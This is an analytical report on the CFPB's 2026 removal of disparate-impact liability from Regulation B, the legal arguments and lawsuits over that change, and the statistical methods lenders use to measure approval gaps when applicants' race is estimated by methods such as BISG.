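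The CFPB answers that the Court hardly explained this part of its ruling and relied on a 1979 case, *Board of Education v. Harris*. The law in *Harris* denied funds to school districts whose practices led to disproportionate dismissals of minority staff, or that "otherwise" discriminated. The first clause clearly concerned effects, so the Court read the second the same way. The CFPB sees similar evidence in a Fair Housing Act exemption that lets property appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected traits. The exemption would be pointless if the Act banned only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, allow conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as scoring age or asking about marital status.

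This distinction between the two laws is coherent, but it relies heavily on the appraiser exemption. The CFPB acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it first passed the lending provision. A judge who thinks the lending provision covers disparate impact because of its own wording would have good reason to interpret ECOA the same way.

Opponents also cite ECOA's rules on punitive damages. Courts must consider how far a lender's violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are not. The CFPB responds that the clause may refer to degrees of intent, and that even reckless disregard for the law is intentional behaviour. A simpler answer is that ECOA also imposes procedural duties, such as giving reasons for a refusal, which a lender can break by mistake, so the clause would have a use even if the ban on discrimination covered only disparate treatment.

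### What Congress wrote in the 1970s

The committee reports from the 1970s clearly favour disparate impact. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments states that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and names *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides to applying the Act, especially on the burden of proof. A House report from 1975 also supports an effects test. One consumer group told the CFPB that a draft of the 1974 law defined discrimination as making "any invidious distinction", but that the subcommittee dropped the definition after a witness warned it could require proof of intent.

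Congress re-enacted the whole of ECOA in 1976, as the CFPB itself notes, so the Senate report accompanied the text now in force. This weakens the objection from supporters of the 2026 rule that the reports came up to two years after Congress had passed the key words, and that the 1976 law only lengthened the list of protected traits. The CFPB argues more convincingly that a committee report cannot add a kind of liability that the statute leaves out, because Congress votes only on the statute. It accepts that the reports would be stronger evidence if the text were ambiguous. A court could therefore disregard the reports if it found "on the basis of" plain, but they would give it substantial support for recognizing disparate impact if it found the phrase unclear.

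The lending rules that prompted the law are evidence of its purpose. Many were neutral on their face, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *ECOA Regulation B Comment* (2025). Lenders required a telephone listing in the applicant's own name, though couples usually listed the husband. They discounted income from part-time work, and they refused women with no credit history, though a married couple's records were usually in the husband's name. The committee argues that a woman could rarely have proved that such a rule was intentional discrimination.

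Regulation B restricts these practices in separate provisions, which the 2026 rule leaves in place. The provisions give both sides some support. They show that the regulators of the 1970s believed ECOA allowed them to restrict neutral practices that hurt women, but also that they could deal with known problems one at a time, without a general test of effects. Separate bans are less useful against a scoring model, because nobody can list in advance every combination of inputs that might disadvantage a group.

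### Nearly 50 years of Regulation B and the court rulings

The Federal Reserve Board added the "effects test" to Regulation B in January 1977. The Board's official comments of 1985 set out what each side had to prove. In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other federal bodies issued a joint policy statement that ECOA covered disparate impact. The CFPB kept the test when it took over the regulation from the Board in 2011. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in the first lawsuit against the new rule, Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have required evidence of intent in addition to statistics showing a disparate impact.

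Opponents infer that Congress accepted the regulators' interpretation. The Supreme Court used a similar argument in *Inclusive Communities*, but on stronger facts. When Congress amended the Fair Housing Act in 1988, all nine federal appeals courts that had considered the question had agreed that it covered disparate impact. The record for ECOA is much thinner:

| Appeals court | Case | Position on disparate impact under ECOA |
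|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit | *Miller v. American Express* (1982) | Accepted it |
| Fifth Circuit | *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987) | Accepted it, but the Supreme Court vacated the judgment on other grounds |
| Sixth Circuit | *Midkiff v. Adams County Regional Water District* (2005) | Assumed it without deciding |
| D.C. Circuit | *Garcia v. Johanns* (2006) | Assumed it without deciding, and noted that ECOA lacks language about effects |

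In *Miller*, American Express had cancelled a woman's card because her husband, the main account holder, had died. The CFPB is right that neither favourable decision analysed the statute's wording closely, but it went too far in its 2025 proposal when it suggested that no court had specifically ruled on the question. It acknowledges both decisions in its final rule. Opponents of the rule also overstate their case by describing a judicial consensus, since two of these four courts left the question open. District courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, mostly with little analysis of the text.

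In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Courts therefore do not have to defer to Regulation B's long-standing interpretation or to the CFPB's new one. Judges may still give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted soon after a law passed and held consistently, which favors the 1977 version. The CFPB replies that the Board relied only on committee reports and never explained how the statute's text supported its view. One industry group supported removing the effects test but opposed adding a sentence that rejects it, because the group thought courts should settle the question.

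### The argument about racial balancing

The CFPB also contends that disparate-impact liability defeats ECOA's purpose. It argues that such liability pushes lenders to balance their results by race, and may lead them to abandon a policy that would widen access to credit because the policy might help some groups more than others. The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, not private lenders, so the CFPB's constitutional objection is to the pressure that a government rule puts on lenders.

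The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing in the five decades that the effects test was in force. It cites changes that lenders made because of disparate-impact concerns, such as revising how they count untaxed income or treat criminal records. Neither change requires a lender to know anyone's race when it decides on a loan. The Alliance also argues that credit is not limited to a fixed number of borrowers, so removing an unnecessary barrier helps some people without hurting others. It quotes an industry group, whose members include the payments company Block and the online lender Upstart, as calling disparate impact a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination".

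The Alliance's argument works well for rules that serve no purpose. If a lender drops a needless minimum loan size, more people can borrow and nobody is worse off. The argument is weaker for scoring models, because a new model ranks applicants in a different order. Even if total approvals rise, some people whom the old model would have approved may be refused or pay more. A lender that picks the new model because it narrows a racial gap has considered race as a group statistic but has not scored anyone by race. The Supreme Court has not treated that alone as unconstitutional. It accepted in *Inclusive Communities* that officials may consider race in some ways when they design race-neutral policies, and it expected the limits on disparate impact to prevent quotas.

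### The federal withdrawal

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which sets a federal policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations that include such liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). It also directed the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies to review their pending cases and existing orders. An executive order can determine which cases federal agencies bring, but it cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

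Bank regulators acted first. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many state banks, removed disparate impact from its examination manual in August. These changes matter because lenders' fair lending teams respond mainly to examinations, as Black and colleagues found. The CFPB also ended existing orders that relied on disparate impact, according to Hinshaw's *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*.

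The CFPB proposed its rule on 13 November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule without substantive changes on 22 April 2026. Regulation B now states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" in deciding whether a lender has discriminated. The CFPB also deleted a comment warning that neutral factors in a scoring system could fail the effects test. The ban on intentional proxies remains. Commenters argued that disparate impact was especially important for automated models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answered that such liability could burden companies that develop or use AI to widen access to credit, and that in any case Congress had chosen not to impose it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many non-bank lenders, joined the withdrawal in August 2026.

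The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has not yet gone as far. In 2013 it wrote the three-step test into its Fair Housing Act regulations. It revised them in 2020, but a court blocked the revision before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023. On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete the disparate-impact regulations. In a later notice about its civil rights rules, HUD still described this as a proposal. Even a final rule would leave *Inclusive Communities* in force, since HUD cannot overrule the Supreme Court. Courts would still hear disparate-impact cases over home loans, but without a federal regulation setting out what each side must prove.

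On 12 January 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a mortgage lender's appeal of a disparate impact verdict, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). A jury had found Emigrant Mortgage liable under the Fair Housing Act, and an appeals court had upheld the verdict. The lender had asked the justices to settle the proper legal test for disparate impact, the level of causation it requires and the deadline for suing, according to Orrick's *Mortgage lender files writ of cert. with SCOTUS* (2025). The refusal left the verdict standing but set no precedent, so it does not show that the justices approve of the appeals court's approach.

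### Two lawsuits against the CFPB

On 27 May 2026, four organisations sued the CFPB over its rule in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, a California group that works to expand credit in low-income areas, are non-profits. BLDS and SolasAI are companies that test lenders' models for discrimination. The four ask the court to cancel the rule, including its new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

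The plaintiffs' main claim is that the CFPB has misread ECOA, but they could win without a ruling on that question, because federal agencies must also give adequate reasons for a rule and follow the required procedure. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that the CFPB identified no concrete problem with the old regulation, failed to weigh the costs of the new one properly, and skipped a required study of the effects on small businesses. It also objects that the public had only 32 days to comment, over the Thanksgiving holiday, and that the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, holds the office unlawfully. If the court struck down the rule only on grounds like these, the old effects test would return to Regulation B, but the meaning of ECOA would remain unsettled and the CFPB could try again.

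Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it took effect on schedule. Both sides agreed to seek a decision without a trial, and their written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. Whoever loses will probably appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which noted in 2006 that ECOA lacks language about effects. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. That is a reasonable guess, although *Inclusive Communities* gives the plaintiffs a precedent on very similar wording.

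The National Urban League (a civil rights organisation) and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on 29 October 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that they sued in the federal district court in Massachusetts and are challenging the same three parts of the rule as the first group: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes. Appeals from Massachusetts go to the First Circuit instead of the D.C. Circuit, so two appeals courts could reach different conclusions about ECOA. That would make a Supreme Court case more likely.

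### State rules and a settlement over student loans

States can ban disparate impact under their own laws. New Jersey adopted a detailed rule in December 2025 that applies the doctrine to lending, employment and housing under the state's Law Against Discrimination. Fourteen state attorneys general have issued their own guidance. Executive Order 14281 directed the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules that impose disparate-impact liability.

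The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group for home lenders, sued over the New Jersey rule in September 2026, claiming that it forces lenders to make race-conscious decisions. This is essentially the CFPB's argument about racial balancing. It is most persuasive where a lender must compare several models by their racial results and adopt the one with the smallest gap, and less so where a lender only has to drop a requirement that does little for its business, as in the shopping example. New Jersey can also point out that mortgage lenders have faced similar liability under the Fair Housing Act for decades. If a court struck down the state rule because disparate impact inevitably leads to racial balancing, the same reasoning would also put the federal doctrine that the Supreme Court upheld in 2015 at risk.

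States can apply disparate impact to scoring models, as Massachusetts has done. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general that its model scored applicants partly on the average default rate of borrowers from their college. This lowered the scores of black and Hispanic applicants, who more often attended colleges with high default rates. The company also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and the attorney general alleged that it had not tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires Earnest to have written policies for its models and to test the models for unfair results.

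The college default rate fits the three-step test well because it is a single, identifiable input. It might help predict repayment, since a college can affect its graduates' earnings. But it describes other people's loans, and a lender that already knows an applicant's income and payment history may gain little from it. If removing it barely changed the model's accuracy, the attorney general would have had a strong argument that a less discriminatory alternative existed. No court tested this, because the case ended in a settlement.

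### What a lender still owes, and to whom

| Law | Credit covered | Are unjustified neutral rules illegal without intent? | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA | Consumer and business credit | No, according to the CFPB; the Supreme Court has not decided | Applicants, the Justice Department and federal regulators |
| Fair Housing Act | Home loans | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* | Applicants, the Justice Department and HUD |
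| New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination | Lending covered by the state law | Yes, under the rule of December 2025 | Applicants and the state |

Whether a lender can face disparate impact claims depends mostly on the kind of loan. A lender that uses the same model for mortgages and credit cards can still face these claims over its mortgage decisions anywhere in the country, but over its credit card decisions only where state law or a court's interpretation of ECOA allows them. For both products, it must avoid disparate treatment and give applicants specific reasons for any refusal.

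The CFPB's rule also does not prevent applicants from arguing in court that ECOA covers disparate impact, and the CFPB accepts that courts have the final say. In the western states of the Ninth Circuit, an applicant can still cite *Miller*. ECOA generally gives applicants five years to sue, so a lender could face a case in 2031 over a decision it made in 2026. By then, both the government and the regulation may have changed.

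ECOA protects lenders from liability for conduct that follows an official CFPB regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. A lender could argue that this covers neutral policies it adopted while the 2026 rule was in force. An applicant might answer that the rule only describes what ECOA prohibits and does not require lenders to adopt any particular policy. The protection does not extend to claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

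The Federal Reserve Board, not the CFPB, still writes the ECOA rules for many car dealers, so the CFPB's amendment does not apply to them directly. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) warned in its comments on the proposal that this would leave gaps in oversight and treat car lenders inconsistently. A dealer that arranges a loan and the bank that funds it could fall under different versions of Regulation B.

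Lenders that keep testing for disparate impact often have to estimate applicants' race, and several asked the CFPB to confirm that this remained lawful under ECOA. The CFPB declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that the agency has no authority over the other laws that require such tests. The National Fair Housing Alliance says that the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce raised concerns that the CFPB might treat voluntary efforts to reduce disparities as disparate treatment.

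One commenter expected banks to keep their compliance programmes much as they were, because private plaintiffs and states could still bring claims. BLDS and SolasAI, the two testing companies in the first lawsuit, report losing work as lenders reorganised in response to the rule, which is some evidence against that prediction. However, the companies need to show harm to sue, and their complaint does not establish how common such cuts are across the industry.

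## Measuring disparities when the lender does not know applicants' race

A disparate-impact claim begins with evidence that a policy leaves a protected group worse off, so a lender that wants to avoid such a claim needs to check its own model for the same effect. Several statistics measure the gap between groups, and they can rank two policies differently. All of them require each applicant's group membership, which most US lenders outside the mortgage market do not know and have to estimate.

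### Approval rates and the four-fifths benchmark

The most common measure, according to Coots and colleagues, is the adverse impact ratio (AIR):

AIR = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

In the running example, the ratio of approval rates is 70% / 90%, or 0.78. A ratio of 1 means the approval rates are equal. The comparison group is usually men or non-Hispanic white applicants.

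The usual benchmark of 0.8 comes from employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which generally treated a hiring rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The agencies meant this as a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap could still count if it mattered in practice and was unlikely to be chance, and a larger one might not if few people had applied. Neither ECOA nor Regulation B contains the benchmark. The lenders that Black and colleagues studied chose their own thresholds for further review, and one interviewee said there was no regulatory guidance on exactly how to test for disparities.

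The AIR in the running example is just below 0.8. The lender could raise it to 0.8 by approving 20 more applicants from B's high-risk band, at an expected loss of 280, or by rejecting 25 middle-band applicants from A, which would reduce profit by only 25 but help nobody in B. Choosing applicants by group in either way would be disparate treatment. But a lender can also raise its AIR unintentionally by approving fewer people from the comparison group, so a higher AIR doesn't prove that the protected group has gained anything.

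The ratio also moves with the cutoff:

| Bands approved | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | AIR | B's refusal rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk only | 60% | 30% | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Low risk and middle | 90% | 70% | 0.78 | 3.00 |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | No refusals |

The score and the applicants are the same in every row. A lender that lost more on each default would have to be stricter, and its AIR could drop to 0.5 with the same model. The result also depends on whether an analyst compares approvals or refusals. When the lender goes from approving one band to approving two, the AIR rises from 0.5 to 0.78, so B seems to gain on A. But the ratio of B's refusal rate to A's also rises, from 1.75 to 3, which makes B seem to fall further behind. In absolute terms B is better off, because 400 more of its members get loans.

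A significance test asks whether a gap could be chance. For approval rates p_A and p_B among n_A and n_B applicants, with an overall approval rate of p, the usual statistic is:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

In the example, z is 0.20 / 0.0179, or about 11. If the lender's underlying approval rates were equal, z would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. With just 20 applicants from each group and 18 and 14 approvals, the AIR would still be 0.78, but z would be 1.6, too small to rule out chance. At a very large lender, even a very small gap can be statistically significant. If the lender had a million applicants from each group and approved 90.0% of one and 89.8% of the other, z would be 4.7, although the AIR would be 0.998. Black and colleagues' interviewees therefore looked for gaps that were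 both statistically and practically significant.

### Gaps in the score itself

The standardised mean difference (SMD) compares scores instead of decisions. It divides the gap in average predicted risk by the typical spread of predictions within a group:

SMD = (mean of B − mean of A) / √[(s_A² + s_B²) / 2]

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of predicted risk, which are 10.5 and 14.0 percentage points. The average predictions are 11.5% for A and 19.5% for B, so the SMD is 8 / 12.4, or about 0.65, wherever the lender sets its cutoff. This makes it useful when the score determines a price or when the lender has not yet chosen a cutoff, but it gives little information about who gets a loan. If the model doubled every estimate, the SMD would stay at 0.65, but the AIR would fall to 0.5 because the lender would refuse the middle band.

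A gap in predicted risk may match a gap in actual default. One institution interviewed by Black and colleagues compared its models' predictions with the past default rates of black and white borrowers, and considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the gap. The running example would pass this check because its predictions equal the true base rates. The check relies on past default rates being a fair standard, which a plaintiff might dispute if earlier loans to one group had carried worse terms.

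In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (September 2026), Atif and Giudici proposed a measure that also avoids cutoffs. They object that measures like the AIR test a model and a lender's decision rule together, so a model can look fairer or less fair when only the rule changes. Their Rank Graduation Fairness metric ranks applicants' prediction errors, the distances between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, and assesses whether they fall more heavily on one group. A companion measure repeats the comparison for progressively larger parts of the ranking to show whether the largest errors are concentrated in one group. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the group labels many times and see how often a difference as large as the real one appears.

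Atif and Giudici applied the method to HMDA mortgage data using four kinds of model, none of which received protected traits as inputs. The test rejected the hypothesis of equal treatment for all four. Tree-based models had the best combination of accuracy and rank-based fairness, and the method ranked the models differently from conventional measures. HMDA data don't record defaults, so an error here means that the model's prediction differed from the lender's decision, not from whether the applicant repaid.

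Unequal errors do not necessarily mean that a model is defective. If an applicant's true default risk is p and the model predicts it correctly, the average error is still 2p(1 − p), because each person either repays or doesn't. In the running example, the average error is 0.18 in A and 0.27 in B, even though the model is calibrated for both, because B has more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. Better data might reduce that uncertainty, but a lender cannot tell from the errors alone whether such data exist.

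### Regressions that control for risk

None of these measures separates a difference in treatment from a difference in risk. Analysts try to do so with a regression, which in its simplest form is:

P(approval) = a + b·G + c·X

G is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, and X stands for characteristics such as income or past defaults. The coefficient b is the marginal effect of group membership, which is the difference in approval probability between members of B and members of A with the same recorded characteristics. In a logistic regression, this difference varies from person to person, so analysts usually report an average. In the running example, the marginal effect is −20 percentage points with no controls. It becomes zero when the regression controls for risk band, because the lender makes the same decision for everyone in a band.

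The result can be wrong if the analyst leaves out a relevant variable. Suppose an outsider knows only whether each applicant was in the low-risk band. Outside that band, the lender approved 300 of 400 people from A and 400 of 700 from B. A linear regression with that single control would show B's members as 10 percentage points less likely to get a loan than comparable members of A, even though the lender never considered group membership. Coots and colleagues point out that online lenders may use thousands of proprietary variables, so outsiders will usually miss some, and that the omission can make discrimination look larger or smaller than it is.

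An analyst can make the opposite mistake by controlling for a tainted variable, one that is itself the source of the unfairness. The lender that refuses everyone who shops at the discount chain approves 800 people from A and 200 from B, even though shopping there does not predict default within either group. Controlling for where people shop would hide this disparity. The marginal effect of group membership would fall to zero, because the lender refused all of the chain's shoppers and approved everyone else.

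Controlling for default risk directly would reveal the disparity the shopping rule creates. If shopping habits are unrelated to the risk band within each group, the rule approves 80% of A and 20% of B in every band, a gap of 60 percentage points between equally risky people. But a lender does not know the true risk of people it refused, and it may have used shopping habits to estimate risk. Adding more controls also makes a regression less informative about a model that does not use race. Coots and colleagues note that a regression with all of such a model's inputs would correctly show no direct effect of race, even if the model systematically misestimated one group's risk. They therefore compared the profits on loans.

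The choice of controls can substantially change the measured disparity. Chernenko and Scharfstein (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Paycheck Protection Program*, studied which Florida restaurants received forgivable, government-guaranteed loans during the pandemic. Black-owned restaurants were 25.0% less likely to receive one than white-owned restaurants. Comparing restaurants in the same postcode reduced the difference to 19.8%. Controls for size, age and data from the review site Yelp, such as the number of reviews, reduced it to 9.8%.

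It is debatable which of these figures best measures unfair treatment. Controlling for a restaurant's size seems reasonable, because size plausibly affects how much it wants or needs a loan. Controlling for postcode is more doubtful, because part of its effect came from the number of bank branches nearby, and banks decided where to open them. Chernenko and Scharfstein argue that racial bias explains much of the remaining disparity. Their evidence includes larger gaps in bank lending in counties where white people showed more bias in online tests, and the fact that black-owned restaurants turned more often to non-bank lenders. They could do this analysis because Florida's voter register contains voters' self-reported race, which most lenders have no record of.

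### Why lenders may not ask

Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, except on home loans. The ban keeps the information from people who might use it against an applicant, but also from the lender's own auditors.

As an exception to the ban, a lender may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily if it makes clear that the answer will not affect the decision and that it wants the information only to check its compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). Few lenders do so. Black and colleagues attribute this partly to the acceptance of estimates, which gives lenders a reason to avoid collecting the real data. A lender that collects the data must also test for discrimination, and may then discover a problem it must address. The European Union, by contrast, permits some processing of sensitive data to detect bias.

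### How BISG estimates race

BISG, which stands for Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with a surname. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of people with each common surname, which provides a first set of probabilities. BISG then updates these probabilities using the applicant's neighbourhood, often a census tract. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to racial group r:

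P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r. P(g | r) is the share of all members of group r who live in area g. The denominator sums over every racial group so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are black and 60% are white, and ignore other groups. The applicant lives in a tract that is home to 4 of every 100,000 black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and tract figures gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the applicant is black is 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%. If the two tract figures were reversed, the probability would be 0.4 / 2.8, or 14%. An audit that uses this method can therefore count a black applicant in a mostly white suburb as probably white.

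The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each racial group. This assumption fails when, for example, relatives with the same surname live near one another. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census also often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many minority surnames because they are rare. BISG estimates only race and ethnicity. Auditors infer sex from first names, but Black and colleagues found that institutions had no established method for inferring most other protected traits, such as disability.

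An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. One is to treat them as weights, so that an applicant with a 73% probability of being black counts as 0.73 of a black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. If φ is an applicant's probability of belonging to a group, and Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, the group's estimated approval rate is:

Σ φY / Σ φ

The auditor can instead give each applicant a single racial label. This may mean choosing the most likely group for everyone, or labeling only applicants whose probability of belonging to a group exceeds a threshold such as 80% and dropping the rest. Coots and colleagues used weights in their main analysis and repeated it with single labels as a check.

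### How the estimates distort a gap

Both methods can give the wrong answer even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose the 2,000 applicants in the running example live in two neighbourhoods of 1,000 each. North is 70% A and 30% B, while South is 30% A and 70% B. The lender approves 90% of A and 70% of B wherever they live, so it approves 840 applicants in North and 760 in South.

An auditor who knows only these neighbourhood shares and uses single labels will treat everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B. The estimated approval rates are then 84% for A and 76% for B, and the AIR is 0.90 instead of 0.78. Using weights makes the error larger. B's estimated approval rate is (0.3 × 840 + 0.7 × 760) / 1,000, or 78.4%, A's is 81.6%, and the AIR is 0.96. Under both methods, each estimated group contains many members of the other, which brings the two rates closer together. A lender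 relying on the four-fifths benchmark would think it had passed, although its true AIR is below 0.80.

Chen and colleagues give an example with the same 70/30 split in which single labels exaggerate the gap. The lender approves everyone in a high-income neighbourhood and nobody in a low-income one, whatever their race. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. An auditor who labels people by neighbourhood counts everyone approved as advantaged and everyone refused as disadvantaged, and so reports rates of 100% and 0%.

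| What approval depends on | True gap | Gap with single labels | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, but not neighbourhood | 20 points | 8 points | 3.2 points |
| Neighbourhood only | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |

The weighted estimate is correct in the second case because people in the same neighbourhood have the same chance of approval whatever their race. Chen and colleagues prove a general formula for its error. The formula uses the covariance between belonging to a group and getting a loan, calculated among people with the same proxy values, such as the same neighbourhood. The error in the group's estimated approval rate is the average of these covariances divided by the group's share of all applicants, with the sign reversed. For B in the first case, the covariance in each neighbourhood is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.70 − 0.90), or −0.042. Dividing by B's share of 0.5 and reversing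 the sign gives an error of +8.4 points, the difference between the true rate of 70% and the estimate of 78.4%.

Real lending lies between these cases. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The data lacked surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Single labels got the white approval rate about right but understated the black and Hispanic rates, which exaggerated the gaps. Weights understated the gaps. The labels exaggerated them because they mainly identified black and Hispanic applicants who lived where their own group predominated, and these applicants were approved less often than black and Hispanic applicants elsewhere. Raising the threshold for assigning a label from 50% to 90% exaggerated the gaps further and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

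### Tests against better records of race

In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) tested BISG on pandemic loans to small businesses whose owners had reported their race. For black borrowers, its mistakes outnumbered its correct identifications by more than two to one. Surnames predict race less accurately for black Americans than for Hispanic or Asian Americans because black and white Americans share many surnames, largely as a legacy of slavery. BISG also tended to wrongly label people as black in poorer areas with larger black populations, and to miss black borrowers in better-off areas.

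Greenwald and colleagues then examined applications made between 2017 and 2019 through Lendio, an online marketplace for small-business loans. Lendio's data did not include race, so they classified about 12,000 applicants from LinkedIn photographs, using software and then human review. On the pandemic loans, the photograph-based classification had a correlation of 0.87 with self-reported black identity, compared with 0.52 for BISG. The approval gap between black and other applicants was 2.3 percentage points by photograph and 1.3 by BISG, so BISG understated the gap by 43%.

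They suggest that lenders may be responding to how regulators measure them. A lender that wants to look compliant benefits from approving people whom BISG labels as black, whether or not they are. The finding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. In the North and South example, the auditor's estimates hide most of the gap even though the lender isn't trying to influence them.

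Xin and colleagues show how both kinds of distortion can occur in the same data. They used the North Carolina voter register, which includes self-reported race, and a version of BISG that also uses first names. Of 433,825 black voters, the method labelled 280,480 correctly and 140,072 as white. It also labelled 82,036 white voters as black. The researchers matched 1.85 million voters to average car insurance premiums for people of the same age, sex and postcode, so the study concerns insurance prices, not credit.

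Based on self-reported race, the average premium was $2.66 a month higher for black voters than for white voters. When an auditor assigns each person a single race label, the regression coefficient for each group becomes an average of the true figures for everyone with that label. This mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71. But Xin and colleagues found a gap of $3.42 with estimated race, larger than the true gap. Both premiums and race estimates depended on the postcode, as in Chen and colleagues' example. With controls for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimate was still too high, at $2.27 against a true gap of $1.74. For Hispanic voters, the estimate without controls was slightly too low.

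Chernenko and Scharfstein also warn that errors in identifying applicants' race can make an estimated disparity too large or too small. A lender therefore cannot apply a standard correction, such as assuming that the true gap is always larger than the measured one. It has to know whether approval depends on location within each racial group, which it can check only with some reliable data on race.

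### Corrections and bounds

One correction treats each racial group's approval rate as an unknown and solves for it. If the two groups' rates in the North and South example are a and b, North's approvals give the equation 0.7a + 0.3b = 84%, and South's give 0.3a + 0.7b = 76%. The only solution is a = 90% and b = 70%, which are the true rates. With thousands of surnames and tracts, there are more equations than unknowns, and a regression of approvals on the race probabilities finds the rates that fit best. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) prove in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* that this gives correct answers on average if the probabilities are accurate and if surname and neighbourhood affect approval only through race.

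That second condition is hard to meet. In Chen and colleagues' example, where neighbourhood alone determines approval, the same equations give rates of 175% and −75%. Real data would rarely produce such obvious errors, so a moderate failure is harder to notice. In a simulation by Fisher and colleagues, adding an effect of about 30 points for living in one area made the regression less accurate than the simpler methods.

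Fisher and colleagues, of the company Stratyfy, also tried the regression on 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles in 2023. The public records have no surnames, so the researchers generated random ones to match each applicant's race. The true black–white AIR was 0.869. Weights, the most likely label and a 50% threshold all made the gap look too small, although single labels had exaggerated it in Chen and colleagues' mortgage data. The typical error with weights was 10.6 percentage points, enough to make an AIR of 0.87 look like 0.97.

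Part of the problem was that mortgage applicants differ from the general population. Hispanic people made up 45.1% of the area's residents in the census data but only 17.4% of the applicants. Fisher and colleagues adjusted the starting probabilities for the applicants' incomes, which reduced the assumed Hispanic share to 26.0%. Together with the regression, this cut the error to 2.2 points. The test somewhat favours their method, because real surnames might influence approval in ways unrelated to race, which the random surnames in the test cannot do.

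BIRDiE, the method in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), allows neighbourhood to affect the outcome. In effect, it estimates disparities by comparing neighbours with different surnames. It assumes only that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. This weaker assumption could still fail. The category "Asian", for example, includes people of Indian and Vietnamese descent, whose surnames differ and whose average finances may differ too.

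Without such assumptions, an auditor can only work out a range for the gap. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show how to find the smallest range that must contain the true gap. In South, the lender approved 760 people, and only 300 residents belong to A, so at least 460 of those approved must belong to B. In North, it approved 840, and 700 residents belong to A, so at least 140 of those approved must belong to B. The lender therefore approved at least 600 of B's 1,000 members, and could have approved all of them if everyone it refused belonged to A. By the same reasoning, it approved between 600 and 1,000 of A's members, so the gap could be anything from 40 points in A's favour to 40 points in B's.

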